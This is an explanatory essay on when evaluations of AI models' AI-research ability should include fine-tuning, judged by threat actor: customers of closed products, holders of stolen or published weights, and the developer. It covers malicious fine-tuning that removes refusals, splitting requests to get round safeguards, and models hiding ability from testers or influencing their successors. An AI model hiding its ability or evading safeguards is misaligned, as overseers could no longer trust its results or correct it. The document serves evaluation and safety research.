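# Threat models that determine whether evaluations of AI research ability should include fine-tuning

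## What AI research evaluations measure and who could train the model further

An AI research evaluation tests how well an AI model does AI research and development, such as writing and debugging training code, running experiments, and improving the methods developers use to make new models. AI companies and outside testers run these evaluations because a model that does this work well could speed up the development of its successors. Several companies' safety policies require them to adopt stronger safeguards if the results show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold.

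An evaluation's result depends on which version of the model the tester uses. Customers get the shipped model, with its safeguards on. The developer's researchers can train the model further, and so can anyone who gets hold of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This further training, usually called fine-tuning, changes the weights by making the model imitate examples or by rewarding it for success (reinforcement learning), and it can change a test score by a large amount. A tester therefore has to choose between measuring the model as shipped and measuring its trained-up capability, the best performance that a given actor could reach by training the model further within a stated budget and time. The choice depends on the threat model, a stated route to harm that specifies who acts, with what access and resources, and using which ability of the model.

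### A research task for an AI agent

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can carry out post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The model being tested post-trains a much smaller raw, or "base", model. It works as an agent inside a scaffold, software that gives it a command line, files and web search and lets it run for hours without a person. The agent gets the base model, one H100 graphics processor, ten hours, and the name of a benchmark on which the small model should do better. It gets no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and a separate language model checks each run for cheating.

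In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's small Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a dataset on the web, wrote a filter to keep the test problems out of it, and started training on about 203,000 examples, but ran out of time 38% of the way through. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a software error, and reached 28.7%. Another round of training in the last hour raised the score to 37.3%. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes, and the agent's model cost under five dollars to use, not counting the rented processor.

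Each agent gets 28 such assignments, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks, and its overall score is a weighted average of its trained models' performance. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the assistants the companies had made from the same base models averaged 51.1%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on agents built for this kind of work, had reported a score of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

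Scores like these measure performance on bounded tasks with clear success criteria. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in July that most AI research benchmarks have no human comparison, or only one at 8 or 40 hours, and that the benchmark problems often differ from the work at leading companies. It also said that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. An agent that does well on ten-hour assignments may therefore still be unable to run a research programme.

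### Why automated AI research counts as a danger

AI systems that speed up AI research could cause harm indirectly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, describes two ways this could happen. The first is a loss of oversight. As AI systems take over more of the research, people read less of it and understand less of what they read, and competition leaves them little time for review. A system with unwanted goals would then have more opportunity to influence how its successors are built. The second is that society has less time to prepare. If models improve faster, abilities that worry governments, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, arrive sooner, while laws, defences and safety methods develop no faster than before.

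In the most serious scenario, the gains compound because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, with some expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and others expecting an early plateau. They broadly agreed that the extreme case was possible and warranted preparation now. They also noted that companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, so research could accelerate greatly with few visible effects outside the companies.

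AI research differs from the other dangers companies test for because the user best placed to accelerate progress is the developer itself, in the course of its ordinary business. With biological weapons, the user to fear is usually an outsider whom the developer would like to stop.

### Elicitation and three kinds of fine-tuning

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. The same model can appear capable or incapable depending on how much elicitation the tester has done. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the base models' score before post-training. A tester who used only the open-source scaffold would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

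Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same gains as such improvements. Most of the techniques they surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models in that survey are long out of date, but this low relative cost explains why fine-tuning worries testers, because an actor with far too little money to train a leading model may well be able to afford to fine-tune one.

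The effect of fine-tuning on a score depends on what the fine-tuning is for. Fine-tuning for instructions and tool use teaches a model to answer in the required format, call its tools correctly and keep working on a task. Without it, a score may not measure anything of interest. One base model in PostTrainBench scored 8.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing would earn 25%; base models often fail to follow the required format. Showing the base models a few worked examples and dropping the chat formatting raised their average over the seven benchmarks from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. The official assistants averaged 51.1%, but their makers had also trained them broadly in reasoning, code and other skills, so that score doesn't isolate the effect of training for instructions and tool use. A leading commercial model has already had all of this training,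 so more of it should add little to the model's score.

Fine-tuning to remove refusals undoes the training that makes a model turn down harmful requests. The result resembles a helpful-only model, which its developer trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. On tasks the shipped model would have refused, the score rises from zero to the level the model was already capable of, while other scores should hardly change. This can determine the results of tests of weapons knowledge or hacking, but it probably matters much less for AI research, because speeding up a training script is ordinary paid work and contains little that a model would refuse.

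Task-specific fine-tuning targets the ability that the evaluation measures, and it can raise a model's score well above that of a good general model. Google's assistant version of Gemma-3-4B gets 67% on a benchmark of function calling, in which a model must write a correct command for a piece of software. In PostTrainBench, an agent trained the same base model for that benchmark alone, and the resulting model scored 89%. For SmolLM3-3B, another small model, the official version scored 84% and the agent's version scored 91%. Rank and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison, since the companies trained their models for many tasks at once, using thousands of processor-hours, while the agents trained for a single benchmark using ten processor-hours.

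A gain of this sort is hard to interpret because the model may have become better at the ability or only at the test. METR raised this problem about the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In an earlier note, METR (2026) had counted 77 successive records in the contest, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR warned that if a developer has already trained its model on this contest, the result will overstate what the model can do on new research problems, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it does so. An evaluation that includes task-specific fine-tuning therefore has to train on one set of research tasks and test on another.

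### Three actors

The changes that belong in a test depend on who could make them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argued that results which specify no actor "cannot be reliably interpreted", and proposed grading actors on six attributes. Technical skill, for example, ranges from typing prompts into an existing product, through building software around a model, to changing its weights. Budget ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang had weapons and hacking in mind. For AI research, the scale needs to extend higher because the best-equipped actor is the company that made the model.

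| | Customer of a closed product | Holder of stolen or published weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can alter | Prompts and scaffold; in some cases a limited fine-tuning service that the developer controls | All of that, and the weights, out of the developer's sight | The whole training pipeline: weights, data, training tasks, graders, methods |
| Computing power | Rented processors for experiments; the developer runs the model | Anything from one server to the cluster of a state or a rival company | The clusters that trained the model |
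| Data | Public data and its own files | Public data; for a state or a rival company, private collections too | The original training data and tasks, and its own research code |
| Staff | One person up to a research team, without inside knowledge of the model | Hobbyists up to a rival's engineers | The people who made the model, with the model's help |
| Motive | Cheaper and faster work on its own AI products | Catching up with the leaders, or building systems without safeguards | Staying ahead of competitors |

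Customers can do more than the first column may suggest. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun without changing their weights. Each run had eight H200 processors and up to about eight days. Claude Fable 5 reduced the training from 3,290 steps to 2,726, compared with a human record of 2,600.

Holders of weights vary more than the members of either other group. Anyone can download published weights. For theft, Zhang summarises the RAND Corporation's five levels of attacker, which range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies. An attacker near the bottom of that range is a single professional with a few weeks and up to 10,000 dollars. Fine-tuning data can matter as much as money. On tests of hacking ability, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) warns that a state may have private records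 of software flaws and so could train a model better than the tester did. The closest parallel in AI research would be a rival laboratory with its own training tasks.

The developer has advantages besides computing power. Its staff know the model's strengths and choose tasks to suit them. AI research is also the work they know best, so they tend to shape new models to help with it. Toner and colleagues report that one employee of a leading company was using internal AI tools to make around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have written himself. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, companies also run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview in house for at least six weeks before announcing it.

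None of this requires bad intent. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI has announced it met its goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A malicious employee might get access to the weights but would have to hide the training run from colleagues, and so would have far fewer resources than the company acting openly.

### METR's guidelines of March 2024

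The question of which changes to allow predates most of these tests. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for elicitation, written mainly for tests of general autonomous ability, and gave three reasons to measure an improved model rather than the exact one being tested. First, someone may fine-tune or otherwise modify the model, for instance if it is "open-sourced, stolen, or can be modified by lab employees". Second, even if nobody can modify it, a large number of users will try many prompts and tools, and what they will find is hard to predict. Third, an outside tester may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. Active elicitation makes this harder to do, and also makes it harder for the model itself to hide ability.

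Testers cannot make every improvement that a later user might, so METR proposed that they start with some basic elicitation, including fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and general agency. They would then judge how easily more work would fix the remaining failures.

Some failures are "spurious", meaning that they have little to do with ability and that a bug fix, a better scaffold or a small amount of training data removes them on almost any task. Examples include an agent submitting its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused, or a model refusing on ethical grounds. The tester should fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. The tester makes an honest effort to reduce them on practice tasks and accepts any that occur on the test tasks. "Tradeoffs"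 fall in between, because they are easy to correct for one task but the correction may cause failures on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to hurry will cause mistakes elsewhere. The tester may either patch these failures during the test or train against them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. METR added in its accompanying overview, *Resources*, that much better results seemed possible, especially for someone with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service.

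Whether a failure counts as easy or hard to fix depends on who is trying to fix it. METR wanted to know what a model could do with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort." The failures it classes as real include gaps in technical knowledge and trouble using information from earlier in a long task. A customer can do little about either, but a developer that wants a better research assistant has teams whose job is to fix such weaknesses through training. If the threat model assumes that the developer could train the model further, some failures that METR would leave in place are therefore among those the tester should try hardest to remove.

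METR's second reason also overlooks lab employees, whom METR had named one sentence earlier. It opens with a model protected by "strong guarantees against exfiltration of the model, meaning that finetuning is not a concern". Good security against exfiltration, the theft of the weights, does keep outsiders from training the model, but the developer's researchers already have the weights because they need them for their work. If lab employees are the actor, even perfect security doesn't weaken the case for fine-tuning.

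The sentence makes sense if the only users considered are the public, but METR did not overlook internal use in general. In a companion protocol from the same month, METR proposed separate limits for possessing a model's weights, using the model internally and deploying it, and suggested that AI systems doing AI research on their own might be among the greatest concerns. By January 2025, internal use had become a main argument for testing earlier in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

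Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the three reasons but avoids the mistake by referring to changes made through "privileged access", which covers both thieves and employees. Yet it discusses elicitation under misuse, and sets the amount of effort by what "a motivated bad actor would carry out". A company improving its own research tools is not a bad actor, and it can put in more effort than anyone that phrase suggests.

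### The rule as a formula

An official draft comes close to a general rule. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), written by the US AI Safety Institute, tells developers to get the best performance they can by prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or other means. If a threat actor could put in more resources than the evaluators did, they should allow for the gap when they interpret the result. The draft covers deliberate misuse only. Without that restriction the rule reads: an evaluation should allow the changes that the relevant actor could make. In symbols,

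$$C_a(B,T)\;=\;\max_{m\,\in\,\mathcal{M}_a(B,T)} S\big(m(x)\big)$$

- $x$ is the shipped model with its ordinary prompts and scaffold.
- $a$ is the actor in the threat model.
- $B$ is the actor's budget, counting computing power, data and wages.
- $T$ is the time the actor has.
- $\mathcal{M}_a(B,T)$ is the set of all modifications that actor $a$ could make with its access, within $B$ and $T$. Leaving the model alone is one of them.
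- $m$ is a single modification from that set, and $m(x)$ is the system that results.
- $S$ is the average score on the evaluation, over tasks that played no part in the training.
- $C_a(B,T)$ is the highest score the actor could reach. For an actor who can train the model, it is the trained-up capability.

Every actor can use the shipped model unchanged, so its score is a lower bound on what each can get from it. With equal money, time, data and skill, an actor with wider access can do at least as well as one with less, because a holder of the weights can do everything a customer can, and the developer can do everything a holder of the weights can. But real actors differ in these resources, and a well-funded customer with a good scaffold and a week of rented processors may get more research out of a model than a thief who can barely afford to run it.

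Nobody can calculate the maximum, since that would mean trying every modification. Testers try a few and report the best score, which underestimates the maximum when the actor has better data or more time than they had. A practical check, from METR's companion protocol, is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. Testers can also overestimate the maximum. If customers are the only actor in the threat model, a version fine-tuned on the developer's private research tasks lies outside $\mathcal{M}_a$, and its score overstates the risk.

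The hardest part of applying the formula is choosing the bounds $B$ and $T$. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that a model can always be improved further and calls the right amount of elicitation an open question. For a developer, the bounds limit the cost of the test and also ensure that the maximum describes the current model. With enough money and time, a developer could replace every weight, which amounts to training the next model.

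## Users of a closed product

With a closed product, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers send text or files to the model and receive its output through a chat application or an API, which lets other software call the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers and API customers in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If such customers are the only actors in the threat model, the tester should not fine-tune the model for the test, because customers cannot change the weights and a score from a specially trained version describes a system that none of them can use. The tester should instead put the effort into prompts, tools and running time.

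The argument has one built-in exception. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and a customer who buys it can change the weights within the limits that the developer sets. The set of modifications in the earlier formula then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{customer}}(B,T)=\{\,s\circ f \;:\; f\in\mathcal{F}\cup\{\mathrm{id}\},\ s\in\mathcal{S}\,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning jobs that the service accepts, $\mathrm{id}$ means leaving the weights unchanged, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of prompts and scaffolds the customer could use with the resulting model, all within budget $B$ and time $T$. If there is no fine-tuning service, $\mathcal{F}$ is empty and the evaluation only has to try prompts and scaffolds. Otherwise, it also has to include fine-tuning, but only the jobs that the service accepts.

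### Fine-tuning as a service

In a typical service, the customer uploads training data, the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer uses that copy through the API without receiving the weights. In 2025 OpenAI let customers train GPT-4.1 to imitate example answers, and train o4-mini by reinforcement learning against a grader that the customer defined. To teach a model AI research by imitation, a customer needs good examples, which are scarce and expensive. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score them, and much of AI engineering has a readily available score, such as how fast a training script runs. But if the service can grade only single answers, a customer cannot use it to train an agent on ten-hour assignments.

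Developers also screen these jobs by checking the uploaded data or testing the trained copy for harmful behaviour. This should catch a dataset about nerve agents, but it is much less likely to catch well-optimised training scripts, because they look like the ordinary code that many customers upload. Screening may therefore not remove the AI research risk, which a tester can check by submitting a job that contains such scripts.

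The most direct test is to buy the company's fine-tuning service and use it as a capable customer would, training the model on one set of research tasks and testing it on another. A tester who trains the weights directly, with methods the service does not offer, may overestimate what customers can do with the model, while one who skips the service may underestimate it. Fine-tuning options can differ between a company's models and change after release, so a company that opens fine-tuning on a model it has already tested needs to test it again.

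### What customers can change without the weights

Even without fine-tuning, a customer can get far more out of a model than a single conversation would suggest. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but 99% with a new adapter between the model and the test, as quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The benchmark does not measure AI research, but the gap suggests that any score obtained with one scaffold may understate what a model can do. On PostTrainBench, switching from an open-source scaffold to OpenAI's own nearly tripled one model's score.

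Customers can also run many agents at once and leave them running. *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* (Punto Informatico, 2026) describes a demonstration in which one engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to build a prototype operating system. The model coordinated over 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop.

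For research, parallel agents are most useful where success is easy to recognise. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and a customer makes $k$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.1$ and $k=20$, this comes to about 88%. A customer trying to shorten a small training run can time all twenty results and keep the fastest. If a new method's benefits appear only at large scale, checking twenty candidates may take more resources than producing them, and the customer gains much less from the extra attempts. The formula also overestimates the chance of success because repeated attempts by one model tend to fail in the same way.

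The developer runs the model, but customers can run the experiments it designs on processors they rent or own. A start-up might have eight processors and a large company thousands, and neither needs the developer's permission to use them.

An evaluation for this actor should match the scaffold first, because any customer can easily switch to a better one. The tester should try the developer's own scaffold and the best public ones, and choose between them on practice tasks. The test should also allow long runs and repeated attempts, up to the customer's budget, provided that the agent picks its best attempt using measurements a customer could also make. Picking it by its score on the hidden test would use information no customer would have. A setup with a thousand agents and a large cluster is harder to reproduce, but a tester can run the same tasks at several smaller budgets. If the score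 is still rising at the largest of these, the result understates what a richer customer could do.

OpenAI has tested a model's hacking ability under conditions close to these. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the safety tests behind the release, describes giving Astra the standard Codex scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, so a five-hour test would have recorded a failure. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the browser's official release.

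### The AI research tests of GPT-6 Astra

The same card contains five tests of what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement.

| Test | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which took its researchers hours to days | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
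| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model on one H100 processor | Share of the baseline time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small base model in five hours on one H100; 12 assignments | Share of the gap between the base model and its official assistant version that the agent closes |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among strong reference solutions |

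Astra scored 78.05% on debugging (32 of 41 bugs). OpenAI says this is above the score of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and below the level that would indicate High capability, a threshold in its safety policy. It shows the other four results in charts and writes that Astra beat Sol on NanoGPT and performed strongly on KernelGen. It concludes that Astra does not reach the High threshold for self-improvement.

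The NanoGPT score is the fraction by which the agent's changes reduce the baseline training time, limited to between 0 and 1. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. PostTrainBench Lite gives full marks for matching the official assistant and nothing extra for beating it. In the full benchmark, an agent's version of SmolLM3-3B had already beaten the official one on function calling. The Lite version includes the same assignment but would give both models the same score.

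OpenAI does not say which model version or scaffold it used for the self-improvement tests, though it reports results from a helpful-only model for several tests of advanced biology. In introducing the capability tests, it says that it tried various prompts and scaffolds "where relevant", and that the results are a lower bound because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could raise them.

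If the tested model behaves like the one on sale, the debugging score is a lower bound on what a customer could get out of Astra on similar bugs with a similar scaffold. The conclusion that Astra stays below High therefore depends on a judgement that customers could not do much better than this, or that tasks outside the tests are harder. Any improvement would come from better scaffolds, more attempts and more time, and evaluators could measure some of it by giving the agent fifty hours instead of five. Customers could fine-tune Astra only through a service that accepted it.

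The tests apply a customer's limits to tasks that resemble the work of OpenAI's own researchers, who can train the model further. A customer does not write code for OpenAI's private hardware or debug experiments in its internal codebase. The tests still give useful evidence about Astra's general skill at such work.

### Safeguards that apply to AI research

Anthropic sells one set of weights in two configurations. Claude Fable is for general customers, while vetted organisations can apply for Claude Mythos, which relaxes some of Fable's safeguards. According to its system card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic ran the evaluations for its safety policy on the final version of Mythos 5.1, apart from some biology tests on an earlier helpful-only version. It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, though it based this mainly on evidence about the model's use inside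 the company.

Testing Mythos is a sensible way to see the underlying ability. Whether the result also describes Fable depends on whether Fable's safeguards interfere with AI research, and in June 2026 they did. In the first version of the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. It explained that recent models could speed up their own development, and said that the limits would be invisible to users. Two days after release, the company revised its account of the limits. Such requests now fall back to a model from its Opus line, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

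The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that around 5% of ordinary queries set off at least one of Fable's safeguards, including those for biology and hacking. The share would presumably be much higher for someone building a large training system. So the usual assumption that safeguards hardly affect AI research scores needs to be checked for each product. A Mythos score could overstate what a Fable customer can do on this kind of work, and a Fable score could reflect the ability of Opus on some tasks and of Fable on others. Hidden limits are worse for measurement, because an outside tester who saw a poor result could not tell whether the model was unable to do the task or a safeguard had worsened its performance.

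Where safeguards apply, the tester needs a score with them and a score without them. The first is closer to what an ordinary customer gets today. The second shows how much a customer would gain by getting around the safeguards, for instance by splitting the work of building a training system into small requests that each look harmless. Neither score requires task-specific fine-tuning.

### Tests by outsiders

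Outside evaluators often test something other than the released product. METR, for example, tested early versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, according to OpenAI's 2025 system card for those models. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so the estimate was close to the limit of what the tests could measure.

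An early version of a model can be more capable than the released one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying that the version of Mythos 5.2 it received "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR found this version a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. These findings may overstate the capabilities of the model customers received in November, but they are still informative about Anthropic, because its researchers had the stronger version.

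Testing the commercial product avoids this problem but has its own drawbacks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that safeguards can hide the model's full capabilities and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few runs for a reliable result. The safeguards are less of a problem if the aim is to measure what customers can do, since customers face the same ones. The request limits still matter, because a large company may have a far higher limit than a small group of researchers. Testing that begins on release day also comes too late to inform the decision to release.

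Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, which did not change the model's weights, is the closest to a test of what customers could do in AI research. Fable 5 achieved 82% of the human record's reduction in training steps. A customer with a similar scaffold and budget could therefore expect to do at least as well on this task. But the contest is public, with a long record of earlier solutions to learn from, and it rewards many small improvements to a single script. The result provides little evidence about choosing a research direction, or about experiments too large for the eight processors and eight days that each run had.

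### Where the argument runs out

The argument for leaving fine-tuning out of the evaluation holds only while the weights stay private. If someone steals them or the developer later publishes them, outsiders can fine-tune the model, so the evaluation should include fine-tuning. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the considerations that affect when to test. A company can withdraw a closed product or tighten its safeguards within hours, but it cannot recall published weights. A developer that plans to release the weights later should therefore test with fine-tuning first, and one that relies on keeping them secret should have evidence that its security will hold.

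Better scaffolds make test results outdated even if the weights never leave the company. A customer in December may be using the same model the company tested in June, but with six months of improvements to the software around it, and the June result will then understate the model's abilities. Because the company controls the product, it can repeat the test at intervals and respond to what it finds. It can also leave a margin below its threshold.

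Fine-tuning is another way to set that margin, so the claim that a closed product needs no fine-tuning is too strong. A moderate amount of training on practice tasks can correct failures that customers may later learn to fix with better prompts and tools, such as stopping early or losing track of a plan. If the model still scores far below the threshold after such training, the company has more reason to expect it to stay there through months of improvements by customers. A high score is harder to interpret because training may have added a skill that no scaffold could supply, so a high score alone is a poor reason for alarm.

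The customer may also be a rival developer. It cannot train the closed model, but it has expert staff, large clusters and its own training pipeline, and can use the model with all of them. A test limited to one processor and five hours is weak evidence of what this customer could do. A better test would give experienced engineers the product and a realistic research project, and compare their progress with that of a similar team without the product. A rival can also train its own models on the product's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's original limits on Fable 5 were aimed at such customers and never applied to its own researchers.

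## Holders of stolen or published weights: the gpt-oss tests

Once outsiders hold a model's weights, they can change them in any way their resources allow, so fine-tuning belongs in the evaluation. OpenAI accepted this in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. In its announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, OpenAI warned that attackers could fine-tune the models and that it would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

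If a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, outsiders will almost certainly fine-tune them. Private weights may never be stolen, so a developer that keeps them private has to estimate both the chance of theft and how capable the model could become if a thief trained it. Better security lowers the chance of theft but doesn't limit what a thief can do with stolen weights.

### The fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b

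Before the release, a team at OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous outsiders could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. An attacker can train those refusals away. The team therefore trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

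For the gpt-oss tests, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model at gpt-oss's level from scratch. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning methods it uses to train its own reasoning models.

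Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it could still answer graduate-level science questions about as well as before. For biology, the team also trained it to search the web and answer questions from public and private collections. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges and held back a harder, professional-level set for the test.

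The team compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which showed what capabilities the public already had. It also used OpenAI's closed model o3 as a reference point for the company's High threshold, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level in both subjects.

The training made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and trailed on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model already scored at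 or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training.

Fine-tuning hardly changed hacking scores. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model remained three points behind o3. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without help. The team also tried training on successful examples from another model and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

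OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject, and the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated an attacker because their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they also did not fine-tune the other open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. A small advance over existing models is limited reassurance because, as the team warns, a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without a clear jump in any one of them.

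### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. OpenAI had asked for recommendations on drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations, limited to those that concerned catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that the team had fine-tuned first. It did not assess the model as a whole or advise on whether to publish the weights. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published account, and METR removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

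METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. On the other three biology tests in use at the time, o3 had already outscored the experts, so a model's result on ProtocolQA could decide whether it counted as High. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it, reran all the models, and added training data made up of procedures with deliberate mistakes. OpenAI also stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have, separated refusals from inability, and showed for some tests how scores changed with more attempts.

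OpenAI did not fully address METR's request for clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check much of the fine-tuning method but not how close the result came to those thresholds. METR counted the other five urgent recommendations as implemented. It writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, although the figures in METR's summary add up to eight.

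The review also left out actors with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The corresponding case in AI research is a well-funded laboratory that builds its own models from the weights.

### Why OpenAI left out AI self-improvement

OpenAI's safety policy also tracks AI self-improvement, but the company did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this category. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI made fine-tuned versions only where it saw "a plausible chance" that they might reach High. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was not close to High in self-improvement and that moderate further training was unlikely to improve the relevant agentic skills by much.

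OpenAI did test the ordinary version of gpt-oss on three sets of tasks. These were 477 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, code changes by OpenAI employees that the model had to reproduce, and ten papers from PaperBench, where an agent tries to replicate published AI research from scratch. OpenAI's closed models o3 and o4-mini did best on all three, though gpt-oss was only two points behind o4-mini on the employees' code changes.

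These results support the claim that gpt-oss was far from the threshold. OpenAI considered its best models at the time to be well below High for self-improvement, and gpt-oss was no better than them. Publishing it without a fine-tuned AI research test was defensible, because even a substantial gain from training would probably have left it below High.

The claim that further training would add little has weaker support. The best evidence for it comes from the hacking experiment, where the model failed mainly through poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and more training on hacking challenges did not fix these habits. AI research also depends on managing time and persisting with a long task, so further training might not fix the model's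 failures there either.

But 264 challenges are a small training set, and realistic hacking tasks are harder to collect than AI engineering tasks with automatic scores. The team's data also had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model's failure to improve at hacking is therefore only weak evidence about whether fine-tuning would improve its AI research ability. OpenAI did not run the experiment that would have settled that question for gpt-oss.

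For a stronger model, the same reasoning could lead to a serious mistake. If the released version scores just below a threshold, whether someone with the weights could push it over depends on how much further training helps. The developer would have to measure that, because the hacking result for a much weaker model would not be enough. OpenAI states in the model card that testing an open release should cover a reasonable range of feasible modifications, "including by fine-tuning". That principle applies to AI research as much as to biology once the gap to the threshold is small.

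### What a thief needs besides the weights

A thief who wants to do frontier AI research needs processors to run the model and more for the experiments it designs. The thief also needs data, training tasks, and staff who can choose worthwhile projects and recognise a misleading result.

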